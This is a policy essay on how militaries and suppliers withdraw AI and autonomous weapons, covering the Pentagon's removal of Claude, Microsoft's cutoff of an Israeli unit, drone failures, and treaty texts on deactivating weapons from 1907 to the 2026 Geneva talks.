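The Pentagon removed Claude but kept using AI for the work Claude had done. In March, while Palantir still had to replace the model, the Pentagon reportedly made Maven a "program of record", a status that makes it easier for the whole military to adopt (Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026)). In terms of the withdrawal game, the Pentagon risked only the disruption of changing models and the difference between Claude and the next best one, because it never faced being without AI for targeting while a rival had it.

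The case is good evidence about technical dependence. The government said in the strongest terms that it wanted the product gone, yet it needed seven months to remove it and went on using it in a war that began the next day. The same obstacles would have existed if the reason had been a dangerous fault. The Pentagon might then have overcome them sooner by accepting slower targeting, which it had no need to do in a contract dispute.

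The case is very weak evidence of whether the Pentagon would stop using a system after an error, since the government did not give a targeting mistake as its reason. At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", while Anthropic was the one that raised the danger of mistakes, and it lost the contract. Other suppliers may conclude that such warnings put contracts at risk. They could equally conclude that Anthropic lost the contract because the quarrel was public, which is closer to Lin's finding.

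### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft, by contrast, could stop its own services. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, kept a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Sources in the unit said the archive had helped officers prepare air strikes in Gaza. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He cited the company's rule against mass surveillance of civilians.

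Microsoft learned of the problem from The Guardian. An earlier review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that anyone had used the company's products to harm people in Gaza. Smith later thanked the newspaper for information that Microsoft could not obtain itself, partly because it had promised its customers privacy. Microsoft and Anthropic both had rules for military customers but could not see whether those customers followed them. Microsoft could still cut off its customer because the services ran on Microsoft's computers.

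The effect on Unit 8200 was probably modest. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the archive out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the August article, and that it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. There is no public sign that Microsoft has restored the services. Israel did not choose to stop, and Microsoft kept other contracts with Israel's armed forces.

### Boats, a command network and drones that missed

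In 2025 the US Navy tested uncrewed speedboats meant to work in swarms. In August, Reuters reported on two accidents off California. In the first, a drone boat being towed suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the water. A few weeks later, a drone boat stalled during a test, and another struck it and flew over its deck while officials were trying to fix the software. People familiar with the tests blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the outside software that steered them.

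The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, then indefinitely paused a contract of nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies supplying the control software. The Navy continued to buy drone boats, which it wanted for a possible war with China over Taiwan.

The Wall Street Journal described an earlier test, in May 2025, in which more than a dozen boats running Anduril's software rejected commands and went into idle. The boats had detected that something was wrong and idled as a safe fallback, but this left them drifting where other vessels could hit them. Sailors had to tow them away and warned afterwards of a risk to life. Drones that land or loiter after an alarm can also create a new danger.

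The US Army did not suspend its new command network, NGC2, after a serious security warning. In a September 2025 memo, the Army official responsible for the network's security approval called the prototype "very high risk". The Army could not control who saw which data or check what users did, and one application had 25 severe weaknesses in its code. A commander using such a network might act on data that an intruder had altered. After Reuters and Breaking Defense reported the memo in October, the Army said it had already dealt with the problems, and the division testing the prototype kept testing it. Anduril, which led the work, called the memo an outdated snapshot. The case is an example of repair as an alternative to suspension, but outsiders have only the Army's word that the repair worked.

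Soldiers in Ukraine have dropped weapons much less formally. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 that many small American drones, including an early Skydio model, had performed poorly under Russian jamming and that Ukrainian forces preferred cheaper Chinese ones. Skydio's chief executive accepted the criticism, and the company released a new model. In November 2025 the newspaper reported that Ukraine's security service had stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets, and had not resumed. Anduril responded that failures are a normal part of developing weapons. Ukraine also stopped using Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, after jamming cut its hit rate below 10%, according to Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post obtained.

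Ukrainian units have been able to abandon a drone model without a minister's approval because they have bought many of their own drones. Since 2025 they have also earned points for confirmed hits, which they can spend on the models they prefer in a state-run online market. When a model fails, units stop buying it within months.

### Sorting the cases by cause

| System | Main cause | Who acted | Time taken | What replaced it | Whether it returned |
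|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Supplier's limits and politics | President and defence secretary | About seven months | Other companies' models | Not by November 2026 |
| Microsoft's services for an Israeli unit, 2025 | Supplier's refusal | Microsoft | 50 days after the press report | Reportedly another cloud | No public sign |
| L3Harris's software for drone boats, 2025 | Danger to own forces and failure to work | Defense Innovation Unit | Weeks | Unclear, other suppliers remained | Unclear |
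| Altius in Ukraine, 2024 | Failure to work | Ukraine's security service | Unknown | Other drones | Not by November 2025 |
| Early Skydio drone in Ukraine | Failure under jamming | Ukrainian units | Unknown | Chinese drones | As a new model |

Armies readily gave up systems that did not work. Ukraine gave up drones that missed their targets, even though its rival had similar ones, because they gave it no advantage. Services also acted quickly when a weapon endangered their own people, as in the boat trials and with Patriot in 2003, but in both cases they kept the weapon and restricted or changed its software.

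No army in these cases withdrew its own system during a war mainly because the system had harmed civilians. Microsoft's decision comes closest, but Microsoft was a supplier, and its stated reason was surveillance. Israel's reduced use of Lavender against low-ranking militants had several causes, including American pressure. Ukraine's reported ban on full autonomy would be wartime restraint, but nobody has said publicly that civilian deaths prompted it. In a case that didn't involve AI, the United States held back a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs from Israel in May 2024 because of the danger to civilians in Rafah. This too was a supplier's decision, and a new president released the bombs in January 2025.

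The pattern fits the argument that armies react more strongly to harm they bear themselves, but it has other possible explanations. After civilian deaths, investigators often blame old data or a person's judgement, as in Minab, which leaves no obvious system to suspend. An army might also restrict a program quietly to avoid admitting fault or telling the enemy what it has switched off. Five cases, all involving the United States, Israel or Ukraine, cannot rule this out, but they are enough to say that public evidence of such a withdrawal is missing from the wars where one would most expect to find it.

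### What slows removal

Staffing may be the largest obstacle, because an army that has automated a task may no longer have the people to do it by hand. Emelia Probasco of CSET reported in 2024 that a targeting team in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could use Maven to do with about 20 people what had taken about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If such a team lost the software, it would have to find and train nearly 2,000 people or attack far fewer targets. People also lose skills they no longer practise, as the experiments with pilots suggest.

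Replacing the model avoids this problem but requires testing. A prompt that works well with one model may produce a wrong or badly formatted answer from another, even when both are good. Staff also learn where a model tends to go wrong, and that knowledge is much less useful when the model changes.

If a model makes no mistakes in n independent test cases, its error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that errors are rarer than 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 answers without a mistake. Suppose a platform has 200 workflows and an analyst needs two minutes to check an answer. Testing every workflow to that standard takes 60,000 answers and 2,000 hours, or five weeks for ten analysts. Showing that errors are rarer than 1 in 1,000 would take them ten times as long, or nearly a year. An army that rushes to replace a model in a few months may still know little about the new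 model's rarer mistakes.

Contracts add to the delay. Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion, according to Reuters, and Claude also reached the Pentagon through other contractors' products. A ministry can cancel its own licence in a day, but it has to ask all its contractors what their software contains. The Pentagon offered exemptions for critical work with no alternative. If that work included targeting, a faulty model could stay in use longest where its mistakes do the most harm.

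### What makes removal fast

The Pentagon has concluded that it should use several models at once. Michael said that relying on one was a mistake regardless of the merits of the dispute, because any company can fall behind its competitors. If designers put a common interface between the models and the rest of the software, operators can switch to a second model without rebuilding each workflow. The switch could take minutes if the second model's testing is kept up to date, which requires paying to test both models.

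Interchangeable models would make it easier to suspend one after an error, but they also reduce a supplier's power to impose limits, since a customer who dislikes the limits can switch suppliers. Changing the model helps only if the model is at fault. If the error came from an outdated record of a school, a new model that reads the same record will probably repeat it.

Disabling a system remotely can be even faster. Microsoft could disable its services this way, and an army can send connected drones an update that switches off one mode. Claude could not be corrected with such an update on the military's networks, because engineers cannot patch a deployed model as they would ordinary software. They have to train a new version, which cloud companies and the Pentagon then test before anyone uses it. An army can withdraw the model sooner by blocking access before looking for the fault, as the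 civilian agencies did within hours.

A supplier that can send the command could stop a dangerous product everywhere at once, including for customers who would rather not know about the fault. It could also stop a working product in the middle of a battle, which Michael said he feared Anthropic might do. An army can avoid that danger by running the software on its own computers, as the Pentagon did with Claude, but then nobody outside the army can stop the software.

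## What states have written about switching weapons off

When nobody outside an army can stop its software, the rules the army has accepted matter a great deal. States have written such rules since 1907. The wording shows how far they were willing to commit themselves, but it is weaker evidence of what they will do. In 2003 the United States restricted its Patriot missile systems within days, although no treaty required it to, while navies in both world wars disregarded much of a convention on mines.

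### One hour for a drifting mine

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and 1905, both navies used contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Some drifted away and kept sinking ships after the war. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1907, China's delegate said that these mines had killed 500 to 600 of his countrymen.

Hague Convention VIII dealt with weapons that nobody could call back. It required a drifting mine to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lost control of it. An anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose, and a torpedo once it had missed. A drifting mine could still cause an accident within the hour, since a current of 2 knots would carry it 3.7 km.

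The convention also had large gaps. States that did not yet own such mines only had to convert their old ones as soon as possible. The rules applied only if every state fighting in a war had joined, and Russia had not, so the convention arguably bound no state in the First World War. No article provided for tests or inspections.

Navies laid more than 200,000 mines in that war. Many anchored mines stayed live after breaking loose, and thousands washed up in the neutral Netherlands. In the Second World War, Germany introduced magnetic mines, which lay on the seabed and exploded when a steel ship passed above. The convention covered only contact mines, so it did not apply to mines with this new trigger. Other navies soon used magnetic mines too.

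The rule on torpedoes fared better, probably because it suited the navies. A torpedo that sinks at the end of its run can't hit a friendly ship later, and the enemy can't easily recover it. But the rule did not cover torpedoes that were still running. In October 1944, one of the American submarine Tang's own torpedoes turned back towards it. The crew saw the error but had no way to stop the torpedo, which sank the submarine and killed 78 of them.

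### What armed forces require of themselves

The American directive on autonomous weapons goes further on testing than the Hague rules. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and testers must examine it again after its software changes. Operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. If the weapon can't complete an engagement as planned, it must end the engagement or request further input.

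These requirements cover design and approval. Under the directive, developers must reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements, but commanders don't have to stop using a type of weapon after such an engagement. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review of a new weapon when the military need is urgent, which is when a rival's progress would most influence the decision.

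In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for AI, one of which is that systems must be "governable". Engineers must make it possible to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", but the principle doesn't require anyone to do so. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had proposed a version that mentioned both human and automated disengagement and named escalation as one behaviour that should trigger it, but the Pentagon left out both details.

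In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days. That deadline had passed by late September, and it is unclear whether a new text exists. The new version could be looser. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert quotes a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to the military's use of AI. But the Pentagon could speed up approvals without removing the requirement that a weapon be able to end an engagement.

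*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a policy the British Ministry of Defence published in 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean watching the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand, so a weapon that nobody can abort after launch could comply. The ministry also wants regular tests of whether an AI system still performs within its limits, especially if it learns or moves to a new setting. The policy does not prescribe what to do with a whole type of weapon that fails.

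### From an American declaration to a Geneva draft

In 2023 the United States promoted its principle to other states through the legally non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not.

The first version of the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, from February 2023, asked states to design military AI so that they could disengage or deactivate a system that behaved in unintended ways. The final version, from November, asks for "appropriate safeguards" against failures and mentions deactivation only as an example, so a state could satisfy it with a different safeguard. For systems that keep learning, the declaration also asks states to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. This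 comes close to a duty to check that the off switch still works, though each state is responsible for checking its own systems.

In a 2022 paper for the United Nations, China distinguished acceptable from unacceptable autonomous weapons. Under its definition, an unacceptable weapon has five features, one of which is that nobody can terminate it once it has started. Because a weapon must have all five, a manufacturer could keep it out of the unacceptable category by adding a stop command, even one that a jammer would block.

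The most detailed international text comes from a group of experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December, lists measures that states should take to keep human judgement and control over these weapons. One is to ensure that people can deactivate the weapons "in a timely manner", that the weapons have mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves, or both.

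The words "and/or" let a state choose between measures, so a drone that no operator can reach would comply if it destroyed itself at the end of its flight. That would not help anyone it had already hit by mistake. "Timely" is also open to interpretation. Switching off within a minute may be enough for a drone that circles for an hour, but it is too slow for one that is 20 seconds from its target. The clause also doesn't cover how anyone would notice that the weapon needed switching off.

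Another paragraph of the December draft was stronger and provided that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they cannot use in compliance with the law of armed conflict. States could keep only the minimum needed for training and countermeasures, and had to destroy those weapons once they were no longer needed. This paragraph came closest to a duty to withdraw a type of weapon, although each state would have judged for itself whether its weapons complied.

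### What changed in September 2026

The group adopted its final report in the early hours of 5 September. The table compares the December draft with what delegates, the chair and observers have said about the later drafts and the report.

| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator | Still based on what the weapon can do |
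| Weapons that cannot comply with the law | No use, manufacture, stockpiling or transfer | Ban on use kept, paragraph on manufacture and stockpiling gone |
| Human judgement and control | Needed to comply with international law | Kept, but for a narrower body of law |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard to them | Gone |
| Mission parameters | No significant change by the weapon without a human | Kept in some form |
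| Deactivation | Timely deactivation and/or a built-in mechanism | Probably kept, final wording unconfirmed |
| Design and development | The rules apply to both, as well as to use | References gone |
| Predictability and reliability | Neither word appears | Added during 2026, then deleted |
| Incidents that may have broken the law | States must have internal ways to investigate and report them | Apparently a shorter version |

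There is only indirect evidence that the deactivation clause survived. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement of 1 September, lists the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon among the measures then in the draft. Three days later, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate referred to the paragraph on mission parameters, so the list of measures still existed that evening. After the adoption, Human Rights Watch listed what the report had lost and did not mention deactivation. A campaign group would probably have complained if the clause had been removed, but the wording could have been weakened without complaint.

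The removal of the paragraph on stockpiling is better documented. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the 3 September session, records why the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, took it out. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language. He feared that "should" would weaken duties states already have, so he left the subject to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the decision but accepted it.

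At the same session he said he had cut another paragraph, apparently the one on investigating incidents, to its essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". How a state learns from an error is one of those internal matters, and a rival would want to know about it.

The new definition could make it harder to avoid the rules by changing a setting. The chair put on record that the definition depends on a system's capability, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. A state could not exempt a drone just because operators usually fly it by remote control. It is less clear whether a drone still has the capability after its owner deletes the software.

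### Who objected, and why

The words "predictable" and "reliable" were missing from the draft in December. By 1 September, it contained provisions to make the weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability on 3 September, but the report the group later adopted included none of the four ideas.

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a Washington Post account based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. According to that account, diplomats from the two countries used about 15 hours of closed talks to get the group to delete "predictable", "reliable", the clause on ethics, and a requirement that people verify targets found by AI before a strike. Neither government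 answered the newspaper's questions.

The United States and Russia had both explained their general positions earlier. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States argued in 2025 that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of existing law. It said that states understood such terms differently and that combining judgement and control in one standard would allow even more interpretations. Russia called the term subjective. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that existing law already covered these weapons and that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions. He added that the weapons could reduce harm and that each state should decide how to control its own.

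The complaint about vague words is partly fair. Nobody in Geneva had said how reliable a weapon must be, so an army whose system picks a wrong target once in 50 attacks could choose whether to call it reliable. A definition or a number would have answered that complaint better than deleting the word. "Reliable" and "traceable" are also two of the Pentagon's own five principles for AI. This suggests that Washington objected less to the qualities than to being obliged to other states to meet them, although the current administration may also care less about principles from 2020.

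The argument that existing law is enough is strongest for a single attack, because the law of armed conflict already requires an army to cancel an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military. But an army can obey that rule only if a person or a system on board can discover the mistake and still stop the weapon. The rule does not specify what an army must build to make this possible.

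Supporters of a treaty want to fill such gaps. The ICRC (2026) wants to keep the measures already drafted and add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Fortune (2026) reports that the ICRC and the United Nations warned in August that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line" by letting machines target humans, though they did not ask for a ban on all autonomous weapons. Austria told the September meeting that separate national interpretations could undermine the law, and that another round of discussion without a clear aim would not settle the open questions.

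Bruun and colleagues report that India and Israel also had reservations about the term for human control. Türkiye accepted the September report on the understanding that it created no new obligations, did not require constant human control of a weapon, and should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

### Two years to "elaborate"

In October 2026, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly called for negotiations on an instrument. The CCW's review conference in November had the power to start them, but any single state could block the decision. Before the conference opened, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed talks on a legally binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

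Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, gives the successive wordings of the proposal as it weakened during the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By Friday afternoon the proposed protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. It then became a protocol again, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and prohibitions and restrictions were no longer mentioned.

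The group now has two years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. This goes slightly further than its previous mandate, which was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are accurate, but the states that used their veto in November can use it again in 2028.

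Bruun and colleagues mention that treaty supporters could also negotiate in the General Assembly or outside the UN, as states did to ban landmines. Such a treaty could contain a strict rule on deactivation because opponents of the rule would stay away. But it would mainly bind states that already wanted the rule, and some of them could leave if they feared an invasion, as neighbours of Russia left the landmine treaty.

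### Duties that are missing

A state that wanted to learn from errors could accept three duties: to suspend a type of weapon after a serious error, to report the error, and to prove that the off switch works. The texts states have written contain only parts of these duties.

| Text | Suspend the type | Report the error | Prove that the switch works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague VIII, 1907 | No | Only the location of mines no longer under watch, when military needs allow | No |
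| American directive, 2023 | No | Not in the directive itself | Internal tests |
| British policy, 2022 | No specific duty | No specific duty | Internal tests |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No | No | Internal tests, with a check on systems that keep learning |
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | Only by implication | Internally, if the incident may have broken the law | General testing |
| Geneva report, September 2026 | Only by implication | Apparently a shorter version of the same duty | No known duty |

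The implied duty to suspend comes from the ban on using weapons whose effects an army can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. If a run of errors showed that a drone was such a weapon, the army would have to stop using it. But the army itself decides whether the errors show that, and it has reason to blame the crew, the data or bad luck instead. The December draft also calls for a new legal review when engineers significantly modify a weapon, but not when a fault is discovered in an unmodified one.

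The duty to report in the December draft covers only incidents that may have violated the law of armed conflict, which leaves out many errors. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado, for example, made an honest mistake, which is not normally a violation. The attack on the school in Minab probably would be covered, because the law requires an army to do everything feasible to verify its targets. Even then, the report would stay inside the government. Separate Pentagon rules already require American personnel to report possible violations to their superiors, so this clause would have changed little for them.

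States have good military reasons to avoid these duties. An enemy can learn from a public suspension which weapon is out of action, and may learn from a detailed report how to cause the same error. These are reasons to delay disclosure or to report confidentially to a trusted body, and they are less convincing once the army has repaired the fault.

The Geneva draft sets no numerical limit on how often a drone's off switch may fail, but the same convention contains a much stricter precedent for proving that a switch works. Its 1996 protocol on landmines requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a backup that deactivates the rest, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The United States, Russia, China and Israel all accepted these limits. The protocol provides for no inspectors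 to test the mines, and self-destruct devices have often failed more frequently in the field than on paper, but investigators can at least measure failures against the limits.
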